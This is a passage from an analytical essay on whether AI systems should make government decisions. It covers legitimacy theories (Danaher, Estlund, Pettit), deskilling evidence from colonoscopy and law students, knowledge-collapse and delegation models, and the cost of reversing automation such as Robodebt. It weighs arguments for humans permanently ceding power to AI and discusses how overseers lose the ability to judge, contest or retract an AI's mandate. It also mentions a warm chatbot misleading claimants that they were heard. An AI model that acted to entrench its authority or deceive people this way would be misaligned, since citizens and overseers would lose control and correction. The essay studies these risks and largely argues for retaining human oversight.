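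Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found a similar gap between human and AI judges in two experiments. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. Participants' beliefs about how accurate and thorough each judge was seemed to explain much of the gap.

These results support Susienka less than they appear to. Many participants seem to have disliked the machine because they expected it to miss something, and that objection would weaken as machines improved. Other people do not share the dislike. *In AI We Trust?* (Araujo et al., 2020) presented scenarios to a national sample of 958 people in the Netherlands, who often rated specific decisions by AI as highly as those of human experts, or higher. All three studies predate today's systems, which can discuss a case, and in most of the scenarios participants'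 own liberty or income was not at stake.

Governments have practical reasons to care about such perceptions. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people who feel an official heard them are more likely to obey the law afterwards, though later researchers have challenged the evidence. Distrust can also lead a government to abandon a tool that works. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The city went back to relying on human decisions and found far fewer defective pipes.

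But people can misjudge whether they have been respected. A chatbot with a warm manner could convince a claimant that somebody had listened when nobody had, much as people in the experiment on manipulative advisers called those advisers helpful. An official might study a case for an hour and then explain the refusal so curtly that the claimant felt insulted. In a survey, claimants would rate the chatbot higher, even though only the official had thought about the claimant's case.

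People's opinions may also change as decisions by AI become common. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for decisions by AI, and Huq expects that what seems dehumanising now may seem sensible to the next generation. Both may be right about how people will feel, but people can get used to treatment that isn't respectful, as servants in great houses got used to facing the wall when the family walked past.

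## Whether self-government still matters if machines govern better

The servants who faced the wall also had no say in the rules of the house. Citizens of an automated state could be in the same position even if it treated them all courteously. But suppose it also governed them better than they had ever governed themselves, so that the streets were safer, the hospitals worked and the poor lived longer. Whether they had lost anything important would depend on what gives a government the right to rule.

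### Results, procedure or both

Danaher sorts theories of legitimacy into three groups. Pure instrumentalists judge a way of making decisions only by its results, such as less crime or greater well-being. Pure proceduralists doubt that anyone can identify the best result in advance, so they judge the procedure itself, for example by whether the people affected can understand and contribute to it. Mixed theories consider both the results and the procedure.

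Suppose an AI system could set a country's health budget better than its elected politicians do. An instrumentalist would say the system has the better claim to set it. A proceduralist would say it has no claim if the public plays no part, however many lives it saves. Someone with a mixed view would have to weigh the lives saved against the public's loss of a say.

Danaher prefers a mixed theory, which counts both results and procedure, because counting only one has odd implications. If only results mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. Nobody could fault a respectful process that led to terrible decisions if only procedure mattered. An instrumentalist can answer that the witness's suffering is a result too, but a mixed theory counts the suffering whether it is classed as a result or as part of the procedure. The mixed theory's weakness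 is that it doesn't specify how to weigh lives against participation, which is what most of the disagreement about AI government is about.

A government's popularity is separate from its right to rule. Weber used "legitimacy" to mean people's belief in a regime's authority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains. If every citizen believed in the authority of the AI system that ruled them, it would be legitimate in Weber's sense, but they could all be wrong about its right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt complain in *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. An instrumentalist may think that accuracy does confer legitimacy, but would have to argue for that view.

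### Why knowing best does not make someone boss

Plato seems to have thought that the wise should rule. Philosophers now call rule by the most knowledgeable "epistocracy". Jason Brennan, its best-known living defender, agrees with Plato in *Return of the Philosopher King?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians) that philosopher kings would govern better than a democracy, but accepts Aristotle's reply that none are available. AI makes that reply less secure. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, makes a similar point about political scientist Robert Dahl's argument that no group of guardians could have the knowledge and virtue needed to rule. A superintelligent system might appear to have at least the knowledge.

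The philosopher David Estlund has an objection that would apply even if such guardians existed. He breaks the argument for epistocracy into three claims, which Brennan summarises as follows:

1. At least some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some citizens know more of these answers than others, or find them more reliably.
3. Their greater knowledge justifies giving them political authority over the rest.

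Estlund accepts the first two claims. By a correct answer he means only that if discrimination against women is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. Nearly everyone thinks that some people's political judgement is much worse than others'. Estlund rejects the third claim, and calls the step from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". Brennan agrees. His sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat, but she may not force him to eat it.

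In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund argues that knowing best does not entitle anyone to rule. If it did, Catholics would have a right to govern everyone else as long as Catholic doctrine was true. He thinks a justification for coercing people must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many people who are mistaken. No group of experts would pass this test, he argues, because reasonable people could doubt its superiority. University graduates, for example, may know more economics, but they may also share a bias that nobody has identified. A citizen does not have to prove that the bias exists, as long as it is reasonable to suspect it.

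Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that a procedure must have some tendency to reach good decisions as well as being acceptable. If acceptability were all that mattered, a government could settle everything by tossing a coin, which is fair to everyone and much cheaper than an election. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer has a duty to hold a convicted prisoner even if the jury made a mistake, partly because trials do much better than chance. Democracy only has to be the most reliable procedure among those acceptable to all qualified points of view.

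Machines can pass Estlund's test more easily than graduates can, because a machine's accuracy can be tested publicly. If a system had predicted floods better than any official for ten years, hardly anyone could reasonably doubt its forecasts. But a forecast does not settle whether to spend the money protecting a village of two hundred people or a factory that employs two thousand. There is no agreed answer to check the machine's choice against, and citizens could reasonably suspect that its designers or training data had biased it.

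Brennan tries to avoid relying on the third claim. He argues that incompetent people should not have power over others, not that experts should. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he concedes that epistocracy seems to fail Estlund's acceptability test, but maintains that universal suffrage is more unjust. His argument becomes more radical once machines are candidates to govern, because if "competent" meant "nearly as good as the best available system", perhaps no human would qualify to vote.

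Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, suggests a reason not to define voters' competence by comparison with machines. Adults may overrule a child both because they would choose better and because the child falls below some threshold of competence. A competent adult keeps the right to run her own life even if someone wiser could run it better. On this view, voters do not become incompetent just because machines improve. But Estlund also says that political choices deserve less protection than private ones, because a bad vote harms other people. He leaves open whether a large enough gap in competence could justify taking power from voters.

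Voters may not have to choose between self-government and better government. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, without its objectionable features. An elected government that took excellent advice from AI could fit that description, but not if ministers approved whatever the system recommended, as most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial did.

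### The warehouse

Estlund was worried about rule by a class of people. Danaher thinks a similar problem arises whenever a society prefers a decision-maker for its superior knowledge, even if the decision-maker is software. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits participation and comprehension.
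3. So reliance on these systems threatens legitimacy.

He illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. Instead of grouping similar products, Amazon's "chaotic storage" software gives each item a barcode and sends it to any shelf with room, so a kettle may end up beside a novel. This wastes less space and speeds up orders. The workers know what the system is for, and its method is no secret. But nobody could keep track of all the barcodes and free shelves, so a worker filling an order has to follow a route that the software plots. Danaher fears that governments could make public decisions just as hard to follow, starting with systems that people understand and adding others until nobody can find their way without them.

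The example shows that people can become dependent even when no one deceives them and they are pleased with the results. It is milder than the political case, though, because Amazon could sort its shelves again if it were willing to pay, and a worker who reaches the shelf can see whether the kettle is there. A citizen whom the state wrongly labels a security risk may have no comparable way to check the label.

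### Systems that explain themselves

Danaher argues that people struggle to understand such systems because companies and governments keep them secret, machine learning produces rules that no person wrote, and each system interacts with many others.

Secrecy is the easiest problem to fix. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as long as it did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings. The court could not check the method because the developer claimed it as a trade secret. Later research found the tool barely better than untrained volunteers. Rost (2026) concludes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that forcing the developer to disclose the method would solve most of the legitimacy problem.

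Machine learning looked like a harder obstacle to explaining decisions in 2016, when even programmers often could not tell why their algorithms had produced a result. An AI system can now explain a refusal in plain language and answer questions about it at length. But even an accurate explanation can leave people with little control. Pamuk makes this argument in *Beyond Transparency* about counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the decision to go the other way.

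Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents how to get their child back, such as by keeping appointments, giving up alcohol or moving house. The advice gives parents the power to get what they want, but it also gives the system more power over how they live, and they cannot ask whether its requirements make sense. Publishing the system's technical details instead would leave ordinary citizens dependent on experts to interpret them, and those experts often work for the companies that built the system.

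Pamuk wants governments to justify the system as a whole by explaining what it is meant to achieve, how well it does so and who gains or loses. In March 2025, the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and revoke the visas of those flagged. Within about six weeks, news outlets had counted 1,400 revocations. A list of the phrases that triggered the system would have helped students decide which posts to delete. But the public needed information about the policy and its errors to debate whether the government should treat posts as grounds for removal and how many innocent students it should be willing to expel.

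So citizens may still be able to understand AI-driven decisions in some ways. Danaher would reject a statement of purpose alone, such as "this system finds tax evaders", because he thinks citizens must be able to examine the factors the system relies on. But he does not ask them to understand every detail, and a government would come close to satisfying him if it gave the main factors along with the justification Pamuk wants.

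### Whether people understand human government

If legitimacy required ordinary citizens to understand the procedures that bind them, as the first premise implies, no large modern state would be legitimate. Few citizens could explain how a tax office chooses whom to audit, and most have no reason to find out, since one vote changes so little. Danaher accepts that people already defer to experts, but calls this a compromise that societies should overcome if they can.

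The premise is more plausible if it requires only that somebody outside the government can understand and challenge its decisions. A journalist can question an official, an opposition party can hire its own economist, and a court can follow a ministry's reasoning. Algorithms can weaken these checks. In the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bertsou and colleagues compare rule by human experts with rule by AI. They find that both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but that AI can make decisions harder to understand, question and hold to account.

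Rost thinks a superintelligent system would change the nature of the problem. A diligent reader can understand a judge's 200-page opinion because the judge's mind works like her own. If a system's advantage came from reasoning that no human mind could follow, publishing the reasoning would not help. But a system could be much better than people at finding answers and still produce answers they can check, just as a student can follow a proof she would never have discovered. Political decisions are harder to check than proofs, especially when their effects take decades to appear, so this only partly answers Rost's worry.

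In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a paper from the London School of Economics, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations the public has or is owed. A minister who hides her reasons, for example, may break a duty to account for what she does. Algorithms do not seem to be bound by such rights and obligations in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that standards made for human rulers do not apply to them with quite the same force. Critics of algocracy would then need new grounds for calling it illegitimate.

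A government should take little comfort from this, because the ministry that installs a system has duties of its own. It cannot shed them by buying software, just as it cannot shed them by hiring a contractor. Danaher's conclusion can still hold on that basis as long as identifiable people remain in charge. Volkov's challenge is more serious for the later stages of disempowerment, when there might be nobody left who chose the system or could answer for it.

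### The case for accepting the loss

Danaher doubts that people should simply resist algorithmic government. Understaffed tax agencies miss connections that software would find, and the money they fail to collect could pay for public services. He also reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities, because officials choosing whom to search or investigate may be biased without knowing it. Zarsky suggests that some of the unease about automation comes from a privileged majority that prefers these burdens to fall on others. This challenges the assumption that human control favours the weak, but Danaher does not endorse it, since software can reproduce human bias.

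The case for letting machines govern is strongest when the gains go to the worst off. Suppose that under health budgets set by elected politicians, 400 infants a year die of preventable causes, nearly all of them in poor districts, and that an AI system would cut the number to 100. Keeping the politicians in charge would mean 300 more infant deaths a year, mostly in families that have little influence over politicians anyway. Estlund grants that such cases have force, because he finds it implausible that democracy could be required no matter how disastrous its results and how much better the alternative.

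People who think a peaceful loss of power could be good also point to the aristocracy, which lost much of its relative power during the industrial revolution. Many aristocrats still lived as well as before, and most other people became better off. Humans might likewise keep their property and live comfortably if AI ran the world, much as retired people live on savings and pensions. Every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, but the law still protects them. If some AI systems turned out to have interests that matter morally, giving them a share of power might even be fair.

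The aristocrats show that relative disempowerment can be comfortable, but their history is less reassuring about what would follow. Aristocrats in France and Russia lost much more than influence. The aristocrats who did well usually became citizens with votes, as pensioners are, and lived under laws made by people much like themselves.

Aristocrats also lost a kind of power they had no right to keep. Estlund describes democracy as "symmetrical subjection", in which nobody has legal power over another person unless that person has the same power over them. Ending the lords' privileges moved their countries closer to that condition, but handing government to an AI system, or to the few people who controlled one, would move a country away from it.

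### Domination, error and choosing for oneself

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as being subject to a power that can interfere in one's life and that one does not control. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could turn cruel and the slave could do nothing about it. Citizens could likewise be dominated by an AI system that saved 300 infants a year and never harmed anyone, if they had no effective way to contest what it did.

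Rost examines a fairly benign version of such a system. It has a limited mandate that it tries to carry out, needs regular renewal, and works under institutions that can override it. Rost finds that it still fails four of six tests drawn from political theory and work on AI safety. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, but Rost sees no such remedy for the other two, domination and reasoning that the public cannot understand. The usual checks would also tend to fail together. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor and replace her. If overseers could not judge an AI system's performance at all, they could not question it usefully or know when to replace it.

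Estlund doubts that democracy escapes domination either. A driver who votes against a lower speed limit and loses still has to slow down. Pettit believes that equally shared control keeps this from being domination, but Estlund is unconvinced. If he is right, the important difference is that the driver has as much power over the other voters as each of them has over her, and she would have no such power over a system that nobody could vote out. Losing that power matters, but it is hard to believe that keeping it would always be worth 300 infants' lives a year.

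The possibility of moral error is a better reason for people to keep control, because it means the results may not be as good as they look. Infant deaths are easy to count, but a government also has to decide what else to count. A system built in 1850 to serve its designers' values might have run their colonies very efficiently. Rost points out that people need good measures to check a ruler's results, and good judgement to check the measures. If the system alone had that judgement, people would have to rely on it to assess its own results. Daniel Viehoff raises a related problem in *Authority and Expertise*. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for other people's unreliable judgement, so it is not justified if they need that same judgement to decide whether to obey.

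None of this shows that people are better moral judges than machines. Electorates have supported terrible things, and a wise machine might have told the voters of 1850 that they were doing so. But it could have done that as an adviser. Giving it final authority helps only when people would reject good advice, and it removes their means of correcting the machine when it is wrong. Limiting the machine to advice can still do serious harm, since politicians do reject good advice, and some of the 300 infants might die as a result.

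People may also value making their own choices, including poor ones. Parents who picked their adult daughter's career would wrong her even if they picked well. This argument is harder to apply to a nation because, as Estlund warns, a people is not a person. Even in a self-governing nation, individuals live largely under other people's decisions. A vote is mostly a small share in ruling others, so a voter does not have the same claim to be left alone as someone choosing a career.

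Part of the argument still holds at a smaller scale. Rost cites the philosopher Andreas Follesdal for the view that communities have reason to run their own affairs even where a higher authority would be more efficient. If a town has to choose between housing, a clinic and a park, all three may be reasonable, and residents can value deciding together as equals. Few would feel the same about predicting a flood. The value of choosing is greatest where there are several good options and mistakes do little harm, and it gives little reason to let infants die. In the health case, a parliament could let the system allocate the money but keep the power to set its aims and to stop using it, which would secure most of the benefit without giving up control.

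### Voting to hand over power

Voters might decide to give up control anyway. Democracies already delegate monetary policy to central banks and constitutional disputes to courts, and few citizens feel that this has ended self-government. An electorate could delegate a health budget to an AI system in the same way, provided it understood the terms and was free to refuse. But the existing arrangements depend on the legislature's ability to monitor the body it has empowered, judge its work and take the power back.

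A permanent delegation of power is harder to justify by a vote. If 60 per cent vote for it, the other 40 per cent have not agreed to it. Democracies normally ask the losers to accept the result, which is reasonable partly because the losers keep their votes and may win next time. A permanent handover would take away that chance.

Estlund notes that most people have never consented to their government, and suggests that it can still have authority over them if it would have been wrong to refuse consent. Someone could use his theory to argue that a system that saves 300 infants a year has this authority. But it cannot be wrong to refuse a permanent system if a revocable one would save the same infants.

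The problem grows as the electorate changes. Suppose that each year 2 per cent of voters die or leave, whichever way they voted, and new voters replace them. Within ten years, the people who voted for the handover would be a minority of the electorate. After 35 years, most voters would have had no part in the decision.

People live under many laws they never voted for, so the delegation is not void just because later generations didn't vote for it. Like any old statute, it can stand until somebody changes it. But the voters who made it had authority because they lived under that government, and their successors have authority for the same reason, so one generation cannot rely on that reason and deny it to the next. A bill of rights may also be hard to repeal, but it mostly protects later generations' ability to speak, organise and vote, whereas an irrevocable delegation would make those freedoms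 largely useless for changing how the state governs.

People may have the right to take power back but lack the ability. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus won his war in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost attributes the arrangement's success partly to the dictator's limited advantage over everyone else and partly to the damage that staying would do to his reputation. In the twentieth century, governments often kept emergency powers long after the emergency ended. A vote every five years on whether to renew an AI system's mandate would be similarly weak if voters could no longer judge the system's work, or if nobody else knew how to do it.

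## How unused skills and knowledge decline

A parliament can quickly end an AI system's mandate, but people would then have to start deciding new cases immediately. If the system assessed disability claims, the ministry would need people who could read a medical report, question a claimant and apply the rules to a case that didn't fit them. They wouldn't have to match the system's speed or accuracy, since a government might accept slower and less accurate decisions for a few years to have people making them again.

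An assessor who stops assessing may lose her skill. A ministry that stops training successors may lose the skill when she retires, even if she was as good as ever. The knowledge that assessors everywhere rely on, such as how chronic pain affects people, may go out of date if fewer people add to it. These losses need different remedies. A refresher course might restore one assessor's skill, but it would not help a ministry that has no assessors left.

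### Working without the machine again

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define individual skill loss precisely. They compare how well people perform after suddenly losing an algorithm's help with how well the same people would have performed if they had never had it. The difference is the "skilling effect", and a negative effect means that using the algorithm has made people worse at working alone. Few experiments can measure this. Of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with continued use.

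The best field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared experienced doctors' results in Poland before and after AI became routine. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats this fall as a signal worth investigating, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

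The drop in doctors' detection rates after AI arrived may have causes other than lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. It also notes that the study covered only 19 doctors and found no significant fall in adenomas per colonoscopy. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so a heavier workload may explain the drop.

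A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent after losing it, an odds ratio of 0.93 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish fall is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside that range, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible. But the AI had not improved these doctors' results while they used it, and they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

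The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, but kept no significant gain once it was removed. In a retrospective study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) did find a lasting benefit for trainees who had learned with AI.

Evidence on law students also conflicts. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes a randomised trial in which about 100 of them synthesised legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. Those who used AI early did better later, even without it, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association interview with one of the researchers. The blog Midwest Frontier AI points out that the other group also had AI, as a final editor. Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas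 Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026) cites a Cornell study with the opposite result, in which students who used AI on a first task did worse on later ones and gave up sooner. Students are still learning, so neither result is much evidence of whether an expert's skill fades over years.

Direct evidence about officials is missing. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025 and found that 74 per cent had used AI at work, but it covered use and attitudes and did not test skills. In the EU countries surveyed, 65 per cent had used generative AI, while only 19 per cent said their organisation had adopted AI, so many managers may not know which skills their staff have stopped using. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) warns that caseworkers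 could lose their skills, but bases this on an analogy with other jobs.

Recruitment may be the closest parallel, since recruiters also judge applicants from documents. Many recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) said they were reluctant to do tasks by hand or found it difficult. One said of reviewing CVs, "I'm not going to read that." That recruiter may still have been able to read them, but a ministry that wanted its staff to read files again would have to overcome such reluctance as well as any loss of skill.

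### The trainees nobody hires

Suppose a benefits office has 100 assessors who each serve for 25 years, so that four retire every year. It buys an AI system and stops replacing those who retire. After ten years it still has 60 assessors, and if they have kept in practice, tests of their skill would show no decline. But if training takes three years, then after year 22 the remaining assessors can still decide cases, yet will all retire before they could finish training anyone new.

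Documents can preserve only part of what these people know. *AI's real danger is what it does well*, an essay in Social Europe, includes the examples of knowing which precedent governs an unusual case and which line in a budget hides a real problem. Schmidtchen, writing for the Australian Public Service Academy, argues that officials cannot learn this kind of craft by reading about it.

AI can also keep trainees who do have jobs from learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026) observe in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that AI especially raises novices' productivity, but that novices who rely on it heavily for unfamiliar tasks may fail to learn them. Managers therefore have the most reason to give AI to novices, who most need practice. Cline (2026) writes in *Who learns to think like a lawyer* that AI disrupts the drafting and research through which lawyers become experts, while the profession's rules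 rest on the assumption that new experts will keep appearing.

An employer can keep people in practice by giving them cases that the machine would handle better. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this as lowering output now but building skill that the firm may need when the machine fails. Each practice case sacrifices more output as the machine improves, much as the housing council's reviewer did more damage once the machine made fewer mistakes for her to catch.

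People may stop learning a skill before AI can replace it. Suppose a course for training assessors costs £30,000 and raises a graduate's pay by £3,000 a year over a 30-year career, or £90,000 in all. If a student thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over the job each year, she can expect fewer than ten years of higher pay, worth about £29,000, which is less than the course costs. At 5 per cent, she could expect nearly 16 years, and the course would still be worth taking. Because she is acting on a forecast, she may decide against the course even if the AI never arrives. If enough students do the same, the resulting shortage of assessors gives the government a reason to buy an AI system to do the job.

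There is little evidence that expectations about AI discourage people from training, and it concerns employers more than students. In the experiment in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), treated firms became more open to adopting AI but did not meaningfully change the wages they expected to pay. Expectations can therefore change an employer's plans before the technology arrives. It is unknown whether they also reduce enrolment in training courses for caseworkers.

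### The MIT model of shared knowledge

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) model how accurate AI could reduce what a whole society knows. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how back injuries heal, from knowledge of a particular case, such as how one claimant's back is healing. Someone who works through a case gains both kinds of knowledge. She benefits from understanding the case, but what she adds to general knowledge mostly helps others, so she ignores it when deciding how much effort to make.

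The main variables, in slightly simplified notation, are:

- X, the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate the truth.
- e, a person's effort to learn, which costs e^α/α, where α is greater than 1.
- τ, the accuracy of the AI's advice about the particular case.
- Y, how precisely the person understands the case, which rises with both e and τ.

If P is the probability of being close enough to the truth, a person's expected payoff is:

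a·P(X) + b·P(X)·P(Y) − e^α/α

The weights a and b add up to 1. Because P(X) multiplies P(Y), understanding the case does not help someone who has no general knowledge. Effort therefore helps more when general knowledge is plentiful, and less when the AI already gives good advice about the case.

General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If S measures the amount of change, and k how much each unit of effort adds to the common stock, the stock in the next period is:

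X(next) = 1 / (S + 1/(X + k·e))

If S = 0.01 and the stock of knowledge is 50, effort that adds 50 each period keeps the stock at 50. If AI permanently halves people's effort, the stock gradually falls to about 39 and stays there. Knowledge collapses only if the smaller stock leads people to reduce their effort further, which shrinks the stock again, and so on.

Whether the decline stops depends on how much people cut their effort when the reward for it shrinks. In the model, this response is an elasticity, 1/(α − 1). If it is below 4, general knowledge settles at some positive level, although better AI lowers that level. If it is above 4, so that a 10 per cent smaller reward cuts effort by more than a third, there is a tipping point. A society that starts with more general knowledge than this keeps a large stock of it, while one that starts with less eventually loses it all. More accurate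 AI raises the tipping point, and beyond some level of accuracy every society ends with no general knowledge.

Moderately accurate advice can be better for welfare than highly accurate advice. Early improvements in accuracy correct many bad decisions, but later ones correct fewer. Meanwhile, people learn less as advice improves, and each further loss of general knowledge does more harm because less of it remains. Each person still gains from a better adviser, given what everyone else does, so nobody has a reason to refuse one, even though the combined drop in effort causes harm.

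In theory, a regulator could keep AI at the best level of accuracy by deliberately making its advice less precise, after a temporary moratorium if knowledge had already run low. In practice, this would be risky. When very many people pool what they learn, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. The tipping point exists only if α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80 per cent of the level that causes collapse, and a regulator who slightly misjudged α could overshoot.

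The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some general knowledge by itself. The stock of knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate AI advice still lowers it. They accept that AI can create new knowledge where a computer can check the answer, as with formal proofs. No computer can check whether a ministry judged a claimant's pain correctly, so the original assumption is more plausible for much of government than for mathematics.

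Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the result from Acemoglu and colleagues depends on how much people cut their effort as AI improves, which nobody has measured. The best evidence they find is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats, and people who save effort on one task may spend it on harder problems. Acemoglu and colleagues also expect effort to respond less to AI in professions with compulsory training, which could include assessors.

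Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model leaves out overlapping generations, and that including them would change its results about stability. Older people do pass on knowledge without being paid, but a retiring assessor can teach only if the office has hired someone to learn. In a 2025 model by Ide, which Acemoglu and colleagues cite, firms that automate entry-level work can slow long-term growth because novices no longer learn from experts.

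### Sahoo's claim that recovery becomes infeasible

The strongest claim about lost skills is theoretical. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines governments after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. Visible crises draw money and experts away from long-term work, so institutions delegate more to AI. Their staff then lose the ability to question it, which leads to more delegation. Eventually, Sahoo argues, rebuilding human expertise would cost so much more than using the AI that no rational institution would pay for it.

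In the model, C is people's capacity to contest and change the AI's recommendations, D is the share of decisions delegated, and U is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise:

C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08·D − 0.09·U)

In Sahoo's model, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year when everything is delegated, and halves in under four years. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or 8 to 50 with other rates of decay, and considers the finding robust because it appears in every scenario. But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise, whatever rates are used. The model therefore assumes the irreversibility it is meant to demonstrate.

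The rates are doubtful too. One source for the decay of unused skills is a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is about short-term memory rather than professional expertise. Sahoo's historical check shows US federal spending on prevention falling from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, but spending doesn't measure officials' skills or their use of AI.

Sahoo's point about incentives is more persuasive than the simulation. A ministry that compares ten years of training with one more year of a software licence may choose the licence every year. If ministries decided purely on cost, recovery would be unlikely, but a parliament could still vote to pay for the training.

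### Learning the skills again from AI

The AI that replaced the assessors could also help train new ones. It could write practice cases, play an evasive claimant and comment on a trainee's reasoning at any hour. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes trials that ended with a test taken without AI. In one, 187 dental students at Wuhan University spent a week learning operative skills from videos, and those who also had ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher. In another, guided use of AI raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations, while unguided use had almost no effect. A third trial found no benefit from either kind of access, and students with AI attempted fewer practice questions.

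So AI can teach, especially with guidance, but these students were learning skills that plenty of people still had. A ministry with no assessors would have nobody to judge whether the lessons were good. This matters less for calculating a pension, since a trainee can check the answer against the statute. An assessment of how far pain limits someone's work is harder to check, and an AI trained on old files might have missed whatever the officials never wrote down. If the ministry had taken the decisions back because it distrusted the system's leanings, trainees taught by the same system might pick them up too. The ministry would do better to bring back retired assessors, or borrow some from a country that still had them, and use AI to help each one teach more people.

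## Whether governments have been able to undo automated decisions

A ministry that wants human assessors back must pay to recruit and train them before they decide any cases, then have them work alongside the automated system until they can handle the cases alone. In a simple model, these upfront costs make going back harder than adopting the system was.

Let R be the cost of rebuilding the human office and T the number of years the government looks ahead. Let d be how much worse the machine does each year than the office would, with money, errors and everything else the government cares about on one scale. Going back is worthwhile if:

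d × T > R

Suppose rebuilding costs 100, installing the machine costs 20, and the government looks ten years ahead. The machine is worth installing if it does better than the officials by more than 2 a year. Once it is installed, the government goes back to using officials only if the machine does worse than they would by more than 10 a year. Between those two points, the government keeps whatever it already has. A machine that turns out to be 6 a year worse than the officials would therefore stay, although the government would not have installed it had it known this.

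The rebuilding cost is likely to rise as trained people retire or fall out of practice. If it grows by 8 per cent a year, the threshold doubles to 20 after nine years and reaches about 47 after twenty. That growth can't continue for ever, because once the last experienced assessor has left, the ministry would have to rebuild from nothing, and further delay would add little to the cost. A short horizon also raises the threshold. Even at the original cost, a minister who looks only four years ahead, to the next election, would not return to human assessors until the machine was worse by 25 a year.

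The model has two weaknesses in real cases. It includes only the harm that a government counts, and a wrongful refusal may cost the government nothing until somebody wins a case against it. It also assumes that undoing automation requires rebuilding an office, but a government can sometimes stop using the system without replacing it.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight. From July 2015, an automated scheme that became known as Robodebt averaged the income in people's tax records over the fortnights in a period and compared the result with what they had reported. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains why this went wrong for people with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other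 half. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so her honest reports looked false. Unless she could explain the difference, the agency decided she owed it money.

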